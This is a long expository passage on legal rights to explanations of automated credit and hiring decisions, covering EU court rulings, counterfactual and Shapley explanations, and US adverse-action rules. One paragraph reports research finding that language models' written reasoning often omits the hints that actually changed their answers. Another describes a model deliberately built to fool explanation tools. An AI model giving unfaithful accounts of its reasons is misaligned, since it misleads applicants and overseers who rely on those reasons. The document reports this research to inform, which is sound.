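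Wachter and colleagues thought the GDPR required only the general kind, which they called a "right to be informed". They argued that a recital can help a court interpret an article but can't create a legal duty by itself. The omission from Article 22 also looked deliberate to them. In 2013 the European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation in the article, where it would have been binding. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted it in the preamble, and the negotiators eventually put it there. Articles 13 and 14 didn't create the right either, because they require organisations to give information before there is any decision to explain.

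Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, thought the debate had focused on the wrong part of the text. Articles 13 to 15 already entitle people to meaningful information about the logic of a decision, which they considered a right to an explanation, whatever its name. The information had to be meaningful to the person concerned, who presumably has no technical training. They proposed testing it by what it lets her do. At a minimum, she should understand the decision well enough to use her other rights, for instance to judge whether she has a discrimination claim.

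They didn't want the law to prescribe a method of explanation. A rule that every explanation must list the main factors, for example, might prevent a company from using a neural network that it could usefully explain in another way. But they accepted that companies may be unable to use a technology lawfully if it can't provide what the law demands.

Both sides agreed that the recital wasn't binding, so they mostly disagreed about how to interpret a vague article whose drafting history and purpose support opposite readings. Wachter and colleagues relied on the history, and also thought it would be unfair to fine companies for breaching a duty that nobody had clearly stated. Selbst and Powles relied on the purpose, since a right to contest a decision is little use to someone who can't find out why it went against her. Wachter and colleagues conceded that courts might one day read a right to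 an explanation into the GDPR.

They also warned that Article 22 might apply to very few decisions, because a lender could claim that even a clerk's glance at the score counted as human involvement. In draft guidelines in 2017, Europe's data protection authorities said the human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Decisions in which a person has real influence still fall outside Article 22, although a separate right in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some of them. It was also unclear whether Article 22 banned automated decisions or only let people object to them.

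### When a credit score is itself a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answers questions about EU law that national courts refer to it. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court had its first opportunity to interpret Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved.

SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and supplies these scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman the judgment calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to delete some that she thought were wrong. The company gave OQ her score and described in broad terms how it calculates scores, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it had used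 or how it had weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

If the lender made the decision, as SCHUFA argued, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its score. The lender would have to answer for the refusal but generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. OQ could then be left without an explanation, as could the patient whose hospital and software provider each say the other is responsible.

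The Court closed this gap by treating the score as a decision. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, software alone makes it, and it has legal or similarly significant effects:

- The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but the Court gave the word a broad meaning that could include the calculation of a score.
- SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically.
- The German court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the person significantly, even though another company sent the refusal.

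An agency's score is therefore an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not anyone objects, so SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions. The German court had serious doubts about the statute that might have supplied one, because the statute regulated how companies use scores and not how agencies produce them.

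"Draws strongly" is a new open-ended standard. It clearly covers a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but it is less clear whether it covers a bank that refuses 70 percent of them after looking at their payslips. By the same reasoning, a company that scores job applicants may be making the decision itself if employers almost always reject those with low scores. A scoring company could try to avoid Article 22 by persuading its customers to consider other evidence, but if they really did so, the article would have achieved part of its purpose.

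The case also settled how fully courts can review a regulator's decision. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse had rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. SCHUFA argued that a court could review only whether the commissioner had handled the complaint properly. The CJEU held that courts must be able to review the whole decision, so a person can still get a court ruling on her case when the regulator sides with the company.

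### The refused phone contract

*SCHUFA* decided who owes an explanation but not what the explanation must contain. The second question reached the Court through a dispute in Vienna over a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The phone company had refused a customer, CK, the contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) rated her insufficiently creditworthy.

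The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already sent her a score and said that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough to show her how D&B had arrived at the score.

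D&B provided nothing further. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city decided that the company had already done what was required. CK then went to another court, which saw clear signs that the information D&B had sent her was false. The score she received suggested very good credit, but in the actual assessment the company had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

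The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what D&B should disclose. The expert said this included the personal data D&B had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said D&B should also list the scores it had calculated with the same method in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation.

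In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of the result it produced for them. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. It must do this even if the system is complicated. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. D&B would also have to explain why its actual assessment differed from the score it had sent to CK.

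The judges based this result mainly on the purpose of the right. In some language versions of the GDPR, the word for "meaningful" emphasises that the information should be useful or relevant, and in others that it should be important. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then reasoned that people need to understand a decision before they can contest it, and it used recital 71 to support this reading of Article 15.

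Wachter and colleagues may have been correct that the recital alone created no right to an explanation, but the Court found the right in an article they had read more narrowly. The judgment is much closer to what Selbst and Powles proposed, since it links the explanation to contesting the decision and doesn't prescribe a single method. It came almost seven years after the GDPR took effect. Kaplow's complaint that people learn what a standard requires only after acting applies to every company that had to guess what the GDPR required in the meantime.

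The formula on the expert's list would help a statistician check whether D&B was telling the truth, but most customers couldn't use it. The plain explanation the Court requires is easier to understand but also easier to fake. CK had already received a short, simple answer that was probably false. The Court forbids false answers by using the word "actually", but CK may still need a regulator or judge to discover that she has received one.

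### Who decides what is a trade secret

The Court ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The GDPR's preamble already states that protecting trade secrets shouldn't lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

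Under Austria's data protection statute, people generally had no right of access if it would endanger a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow this, because a member state can't decide in advance how the balance between access and trade secrets will come out in every case. EU law therefore requires case-by-case judgment, although a rule like Austria's would have been quicker and more predictable.

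The approach prevents companies from ending a dispute by invoking secrecy, as SCHUFA had tried to do with OQ. But somebody has to examine the secret each time and must know enough about scoring to tell a valuable method from an ordinary one. A company can also still delay the dispute by making a weak claim of secrecy.

### Explaining a refusal without revealing the formula

Counterfactual explanations can reduce the conflict between secrecy and explanation. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept an account of how far "a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result. Wachter and Mittelstadt, two of the researchers who had denied that the right existed, had proposed something very similar with Russell years before. Their paper, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), gives the example of a lender telling an applicant that it refused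 her loan because her income was £30,000, and would have offered it had her income been £45,000. The three researchers wanted companies to provide such statements for every automated decision, including favourable ones and those in which a person had also played a part.

To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for invented data that would produce the desired result while staying as close as possible to the person's real data. Call the real data *x*, the invented data *x′*, the model's output for the invented data *f*(*x′*) and the desired output *y′*. The computer looks for the *x′* that minimises

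- λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first part is the squared gap between the output and the desired output. The second part, *d*, is the distance between the invented data and the real data. The number λ sets how much the gap counts relative to the distance, and the computer raises λ until the gap is small enough.

A one-year change in age is not comparable to a one-euro change in income, so the distance needs a common scale. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the item's *median absolute deviation* (MAD), a measure of how much the item usually varies. The MAD is the median of the absolute differences between each person's value and the median value. The total distance is the sum of the scaled changes.

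In an invented example, a lender scores applicants by subtracting twice their debts from their income, both in thousands of euros. It lends to anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and debts of €10,000 scores 30 − (2 × 10) = 10, so the lender refuses her. The MAD is €8,000 for income and €2,000 for debts.

She could reach 20 with an income of €40,000. The change of €10,000 gives a distance of 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25. She could also reach 20 by cutting her debts to €5,000, at a distance of 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. The computer would select the income change because its distance is smaller.

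If λ is too small, the formula's best answer is an income too low to get her the loan. At λ = 0.01, that answer is €33,750, which gives a score of only 13.75. At λ = 1, it is €39,937.50, about €60 short of what she needs, and larger values of λ bring it closer to that amount.

The answer also depends on the people with whom the lender compares her. If debts vary more widely among them, with a MAD of €5,000, the result changes:

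| Change that would bring the score to 20 | Distance if the MAD of debts is €2,000 | Distance if it is €5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises to €40,000 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Debts fall to €5,000 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Income rises to €35,000 and debts fall to €7,500 | 1.875 | 1.125 |

The change in debts now has the smallest distance, although neither the applicant nor the lender's formula has changed. The mixed change never has the smallest distance, which is useful because people more easily understand an explanation that changes only one or two things.

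Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test scores. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With an unscaled distance, the answers could be absurd. One required a student's earlier grade average to change from 3.7 to minus 1.6. Scaling the distance by the MAD left the earlier grades unchanged and altered the test scores. For the two Black students in their examples, it also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race.

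The researchers warn that race may have affected a decision even if a counterfactual doesn't mention it, because a counterfactual describes only some of the changes that would have altered the result.

### Which counterfactual is the person owed?

The refused applicant could truthfully receive either of these explanations:

- "If your income had been €40,000, we would have lent you the money."
- "If your debts had been €5,000, we would have lent you the money."

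One explanation may be much more useful to her than the other. If she has savings, she could pay off €5,000 of debt next week, but she probably can't get a raise of a third. Or suppose the lender's records are wrong and her debts really are €5,000. The explanation about debts would alert her to the mistake, while the one about income might persuade her that the refusal was correct.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the counterfactual closest to a person's actual circumstances isn't necessarily the explanation she needs, and suggest that several different counterfactuals will often be more helpful. The choice could depend on which facts she can change. Wachter and colleagues also distinguish three purposes: understanding a decision, contesting it, and learning how to get a better result next time. A counterfactual about income might help her understand the decision but not help her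 contest it or get a better result.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the Court didn't specify which variations a company must describe, but it held that the main purpose of the information is to let people give their view and contest the decision. On that basis the applicant should probably get both explanations, because she needs to know about any item that, if recorded wrongly, could have changed the result. She should also get a list of the data used, since a counterfactual mentions only the items it changes. Leaving the choice of explanation to the lender would be risky, because a lender whose system relied on something unlawful could pick a true counterfactual that didn't mention it.

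Giving more counterfactuals also reveals more of the lender's formula. From the two explanations above, the applicant could work out that €10,000 more income has the same effect as €5,000 less debt, so the lender gives a euro of debt twice the weight of a euro of income. This example has only two items, so the applicant would then know the whole weighting. A real system may combine dozens of items in more complicated ways, and a few counterfactuals would reveal much less of it. But a competitor could submit many invented applications and collect the answers. If a lender objected that the explanations revealed too much of its formula, the authority or court would have to decide how many were enough.

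Another weakness of counterfactuals as advice is that the simple method treats each item as independent, although an applicant who took a better-paid job might have to move and borrow more. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification because an accurate model of cause and effect would be hard to build and to explain to a customer. The lender may also change its model before the applicant reapplies, so the explanation doesn't guarantee a loan.

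### What people receive when they ask

In both cases, the person who asked for an explanation got a poor answer. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms, and D&B sent an answer that was vague and apparently untrue. Both companies withheld the factors and weights that might have explained the result. But people who get a satisfactory answer have no reason to sue, so court cases can't show how common bad answers are.

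The OQ and CK cases show how hard the right can be to enforce. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the CJEU's ruling. CK won in an Austrian court in 2019, and the CJEU ruled more than five years after that. Even then, the case had to go back to Vienna for a decision on what D&B must tell her. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a €10 phone contract. In CK's case, the duty was binding and an Austrian court had found a breach, but the duty had little effect because the city didn't enforce that court's ruling.

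Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who study technology law, argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation was unlikely to be a complete remedy for algorithmic harm, partly because it was unclear when the right applied. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they thought companies could provide meaningful information more easily than people commonly assumed. But they feared a "transparency fallacy", in which a right looks like a remedy without providing one, because privacy law has long left too much of the work to the average person.

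The burden may be lighter for people who act together. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers have used GDPR data requests to defend their rights as workers. Drivers can compare the answers they receive and share the cost of a lawyer, which somebody turned down for a loan usually can't do. A single ruling can also help people who never sue. The prohibition in *SCHUFA* applies to a credit agency's scores even when the applicant doesn't know about Article 22.

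### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. AK Europa (2026), which represents the Austrian Chamber of Labour in Brussels and opposes the change, reports that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban in Article 22 and make automated decisions easier. The change could affect explanations because Article 15(1)(h) refers to Article 22 to define the decisions it covers. Turki describes a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the package as a whole would weaken workers' data rights.

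The member states seem to have been less enthusiastic. The Council produced its first compromise draft in February 2026. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22. The negotiators circulated a revised text in May, and the Council announced its final negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). If that position follows the February draft on this point, the member states will oppose the Commission's change when the negotiations begin.

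Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that on 25 October the European Parliament still had no position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the proposed GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Parliament and the Council must both agree before Article 22 can change, so companies remain bound by the prohibition as the Court interpreted it in *SCHUFA*.

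## The American duty to give reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons since the 1970s, decades before the GDPR entitled Europeans to "meaningful information" about automated decisions. The American duty applies whether software or a loan officer makes the decision. It is also much more detailed, because federal officials have specified which reasons are too vague, roughly how many a lender should give and how it can derive them from a credit score. A lender that follows these instructions exactly can still choose which reason to put first.

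### What a lender has to send

The duty to give reasons comes mainly from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. Congress added this requirement in 1976. Regulation B supplies the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, publishes an official commentary on it. The duty covers *adverse action*, a legal term that includes refusing a loan, closing an account and declining to raise a credit limit.

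A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific and to indicate the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal. It isn't enough to write that she failed to reach the qualifying score, or that the lender followed its internal policy. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* adds several instructions:

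- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car counted against her, the lender has to tell her so.
- Regulation B sets no number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help.
- The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

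Under the last instruction, an American notice gives much less detail than the explanation the European Court of Justice required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An applicant who reads "length of residence" can probably guess that she moved too recently, but not how long she would have needed to live at her address.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds duties for lenders that use reports from credit bureaus, the companies that collect people's borrowing records. The lender must name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute any errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four *key factors* that lowered it, in order of importance, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about her credit. Employers, landlords and insurers have similar duties when they use these reports.

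A lender that sends only the key factors has not complied with ECOA, because those factors explain the score and ECOA requires reasons for the lender's decision. In the official sample notice, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, the lender states that the bureau "played no part in our decision". The European court rejected much the same argument in *SCHUFA*. But the American applicant is at least legally entitled to an explanation of both the score and the decision.

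### Two baselines, two main reasons

Lenders have traditionally used *scorecards*, which award points for each factor and add them up. Suppose an applicant gets 60 points for her payment history and 30 for her credit use (the share of her available credit she has already borrowed), and her total of 90 is too low. To find the main reason for refusing her, the lender needs to know how many points she might have been expected to get for each factor, which depends on whom it compares her with.

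| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of those who only just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 90 | 30 | 85 | 25 |
| Credit use | 30 | 70 | 40 | 50 | 20 |

She falls furthest behind on credit use when compared with all applicants, but on payment history when compared with those who only just passed, even though her record and the scorecard are the same in both comparisons.

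Under the commentary, a lender may use either comparison, looking for the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for people "at or slightly above the minimum passing score" or below the average for "all applicants". It may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison. If there are only two factors, the lender would probably list both, so the choice of method would affect only their order. But with 20 factors and room for four reasons, the choice could determine whether a factor is listed at all.

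*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a baseline close to the pass mark. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and to help her see where she fell short. Comparing her with people who passed easily does this poorly. The argument seems right for an applicant who wants to reapply, although Regulation B leaves the choice of baseline to the lender.

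The phrase "substantially similar" is also less precise than the rest of the commentary. It could mean that another method must produce the same four reasons, the same order or only a broadly comparable list. In the terms used earlier, the rule contains an open-ended standard, and lenders that have replaced scorecards with machine-learned models rely on that standard.

### Dividing up a score that has no points

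A *gradient-boosted* model, a common choice in credit scoring, combines the results of many small decision trees. In such a model, high credit use might matter little for someone who has never missed a payment but a lot for someone who has. Credit use therefore has no fixed number of points that the lender could compare with an average, so the lender needs feature attribution to divide the score among the inputs.

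The best-known methods use *Shapley values*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to share out the gains from cooperation. The lender starts from a baseline record, such as that of a typical approved applicant, and switches its features one at a time to the refused applicant's values, noting how much the score moves at each switch. Because the result depends on the order, the method averages over every possible order. The Shapley value of feature *j* is

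- φⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* that can be formed from the other features, including the empty group. Here *n* is the number of features, and |*S*| is the number in the group. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The second bracket is the change in output when feature *j* is added to *S*, and the first is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*.

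Take an invented model with two features and a risk score that leads to refusal above 20:

| Record | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Baseline: no missed payments, low credit use | 10 |
| Missed payments only | 14 |
| High credit use only | 12 |
| The applicant: both | 24 |

If missed payments go in first, they add 4 (from 10 to 14) and credit use then adds 10. If credit use goes in first, it adds 2 and missed payments then add 12. The formula gives each order a weight of one half:

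- missed payments: ½ × 4 + ½ × 12 = 8
- high credit use: ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 6

The two values add up to 14, the whole gap between the applicant and the baseline. The method is attractive because it accounts for the full gap without counting any part twice. On an ordinary scorecard, where each factor has its own points, Shapley values match the shortfalls in the earlier table. A lender can therefore reasonably argue that the method extends what the commentary already allows.

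But if she had never missed a payment, her risk score would fall by 12 rather than 8, to the level for high credit use alone, and the lender would approve her. The method also needs much more computation as features are added, since 20 features form more than a million groups, so software packages such as SHAP use shortcuts or estimates.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing reasons with Shapley values. The bank first combines related inputs into factors that it can name to a customer, so that several measures of credit history become one reason. It then calculates how much each factor contributes to the gap between the applicant and an approved reference profile, and lists the largest contributors in the notice.

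An example in their paper shows that this procedure can hide the most useful reason. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments raise it by 3 on their own, and recent credit applications by 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in the score if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
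| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent applications for credit | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the bureau had recorded her credit use wrongly, nothing in the notice would prompt her to check it.

Ranking factors by the last column isn't a complete solution either. Some models add a penalty if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so the last column would show zero for each factor and the notice would omit the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a baseline near the pass mark better serves the law's purposes, but they don't settle how to treat factors that work together.

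Even if a lender compares an applicant with people who narrowly passed, it can still choose which of those people to use, and that choice can change the main reason it gives. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulated applicant who had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53 percent of her available credit. When she was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the missed payment contributed most to her score. When she was compared with only those whose payment histories were more like hers, who used 27 percent of their credit on average, her credit use contributed most. Both groups had only just passed, so a lender could use the commentary's wording to defend either comparison.

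Sudjianto and Burakov also distinguish a factor's effect on the score from how much it helps predict whether the applicant will default. If people with the same missed payments and other records default 10 percent of the time, and learning about an applicant's borrowing raises her estimated risk to 20 percent, then her borrowing is informative. If the rest of her record already reflected the same financial trouble, her borrowing might barely change the estimate, even though the model gave it a lot of weight. The lender must report what its model used, so a notice can describe the model accurately even when the model's estimate of her risk is wrong.

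### How accurate the explanations are

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model behaved. Regulation B requires something close to this, since lenders must give the factors "actually considered or scored". But tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results. Suppose a model refuses anyone with missed payments or heavy borrowing, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only missed payments does well on a *sufficiency* test, because that factor alone is enough for a refusal. It does badly on a *comprehensiveness* test, which measures whether removing the named factor changes the outcome, because the heavy borrowing still triggers a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues prove that two such tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

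The methods also disagree in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six attribution methods to the same models, using data that included German loan applicants, and found that the methods often differed on which features mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed regularly met such conflicts and mostly settled them by rules of thumb, such as preferring a familiar method. When several defensible methods disagree, a lender can choose the one that gives the least awkward reasons. The disagreement doesn't prove that any particular explanation is false, since two methods can measure slightly different things.

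A dishonest lender could even design a model to mislead the tools used to explain it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, tested this on two popular tools that explain a model by altering a person's data and observing how the output changes. Many of the altered records don't resemble those of any real person. The researchers built a model that detected such records and applied a rule based on a harmless feature to them, but used race or sex to decide real cases. The tools often reported that the harmless feature was driving the decisions, and LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

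This attack requires deliberate fraud, and an examiner with access to the lender's code might well find it. The weakness it exploits can also cause honest mistakes. A tool that changes someone's card balance but leaves the percentage of credit used unchanged creates an impossible record, and the model's response to that record may mean very little. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by treating balance, limit and percentage used as one block.

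The most relevant tests for lenders come from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), by FinRegLab, a non-profit research group, and researchers at Stanford. The study examined tools from seven companies, along with free alternatives, on models that predicted credit card default. One test changed the features that a tool had named as drivers of the predicted risk and measured how much that risk moved. If the tool was right, changing those features should change the predicted risk more than changing features at random. Some tools passed such tests even on complex models, but quality varied and no tool was best at everything.

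These results are more encouraging than the work on disagreement and fraud. They suggest that a competent lender can produce reasonably accurate reasons from a complex model if it picks a suitable tool and checks the output. They don't show how often lenders do this. The companies had also volunteered their tools, so companies with weaker ones may have stayed out.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

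A lender that used a large language model to assess applications could ask the model to explain a refusal. The answer might be wrong about what caused the decision, even though it would probably be fluent and specific and would look much more like an explanation than a list of Shapley values does.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the models changed their answers to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 percent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Turpin and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2023 with older models, which gave plausible reasons for answers that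 the researchers had in fact steered.

The same thing could easily happen with credit, though newer models may do better and exam questions with planted hints differ from loan files. An applicant might be refused because of her postcode while the model's explanation cited her debts, and a lender that copied that explanation into a notice would be giving a false reason. The lender could use the researchers' method to test the model's behaviour directly, changing only the postcode and seeing whether the decision changes, instead of relying on the model's explanation.

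### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders should use models that people can read directly instead of trying to explain complex ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, the lender could use it to make the decisions and wouldn't need the original.

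Rudin also disputed that readable models have to be less accurate. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest on explaining a model of home-equity loans. Her team submitted a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. It grouped the inputs into a few subscores and combined them, and its accuracy was close to that of the best complex models the team tried. Credit records consist largely of a few dozen meaningful numbers, so this result probably applies to many lenders. It's less likely to apply to a lender that uses raw bank transactions or text, because complex models can find more patterns in that kind of data.

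Readable models also take more work to build, since analysts have to choose sensible features and the computer has to search under tight constraints. Competitors can copy a simple formula more easily than a complex one. Where a complex model predicts better, giving it up can hurt applicants, because a simpler model will refuse some people who would have repaid.

Using a readable model also wouldn't determine which reason to give. The scorecard that produced two different main reasons was fully readable, and the reasons differed only because the baselines did. Rudin's proposal has the large benefit of removing the risk that an explanation misdescribes the model, but someone still has to decide what to compare the applicant with.

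### The CFPB's circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders have the same duty to give reasons whatever technology they use, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so means it can't give specific and accurate reasons. In a note, the CFPB added that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model. Lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models.

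A year later, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders that ticked the closest reason on the official sample form. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, the lender probably couldn't write "insufficient projected income", even if it thought the profession suggested low future earnings. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The lender would likely need to give details such as the type of shop or what he bought.

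The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, mainly because its new leadership preferred not to issue guidance. The National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for borrowers, observes in its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the agency didn't question the content of any of them. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency's statement that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final".

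The circulars were policy statements that created no new duties, so their withdrawal changes less than it seems to. They applied the statute, Regulation B and the commentary to AI, and those texts still require accurate and specific reasons. NCLC (2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. But lenders no longer have an official answer to the question about professions, and they have less reason to expect the CFPB to pursue them over it.

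The CFPB has since changed Regulation B itself. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of them to the notices. The most important removed the *effects test*, under which a lending policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even unintentionally. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and another organisation sued the agency in October over the changes. Without the effects test, exposing discrimination may depend more on the reasons given to individual applicants. Those reasons aren't well suited to this, because a woman who learns that her credit history was too short can't tell whether the same model refuses women more often than men.

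Bank examiners could check whether notices are accurate. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, which the OCC calls "super intelligence". According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework covers credit decisions but leaves banks' legal duties unchanged and sets no enforceable requirements. In the framework, the OCC acknowledges that AI can make an outcome harder to explain.

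Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complained that the OCC's framework ignores the risk that AI will refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Federal law already comes close to guaranteeing the explanation. The audits would add more, because an applicant, like CK in Vienna, may need outside help to discover that a plausible reason is false.

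From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used in refusing them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). If a bank wrongly recorded an applicant's credit use as 90 percent, she could spot the error from that figure, but not from a notice that gave only "credit use" as the reason.

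### Whether notices help applicants or change models

When Congress required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, it expected them to become less likely to discriminate. It also expected applicants to learn how to improve their chances and to notice when a lender had relied on wrong information. There is little direct evidence on whether the duty has had these effects. It has covered lenders nationwide since the 1970s, so researchers have no obvious comparison group of refused applicants who received no reasons.

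Mistakes in credit reports are a real problem, so giving reasons could help people correct them. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2013 that about one in five consumers in a study had an error on a credit report that a bureau corrected after they disputed it. For about one in twenty participants, the correction was large enough that they might have qualified for cheaper credit. But the researchers helped participants go through their reports, while a refused applicant has to do it alone, with only the brief reasons in a letter as a guide.

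There is some experimental evidence that information about credit can change behaviour. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, studied more than 400,000 people with student loans. Those who received emails reminding them that they could look up their credit score were afterwards less likely to fall behind on payments. A refusal letter may have a weaker or stronger effect, since these emails went to existing borrowers and only reminded them about a score.

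The duty has clearly affected how lenders explain their models. Banks group inputs into factors that they can name, and software companies sell tools for producing reasons. It is much harder to tell whether lenders have dropped any factor because they would have had to disclose it. In a 2008 lawsuit that the CFPB cited in its 2023 circular, the Federal Trade Commission accused the card company CompuCredit of limiting customers' credit partly because they had used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. A lender that had to write "you shopped at a pawn shop" might stop using the information to avoid complaints. It might also keep using the information and write "purchasing history". The circular warned against doing this, but the CFPB has since withdrawn it.

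## New York City's audit rule for hiring software

Some discrimination can't be detected from the reasons given to one applicant, only by comparing results for whole groups of people. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain such a comparison, called a *bias audit*, for certain software they use to choose among job applicants, and to publish the results. The city council passed the law in 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that no other jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial software. The requirement is close to a pure rule, because city officials specified the formula, the groups to compare and even the part of the website where the results must appear.

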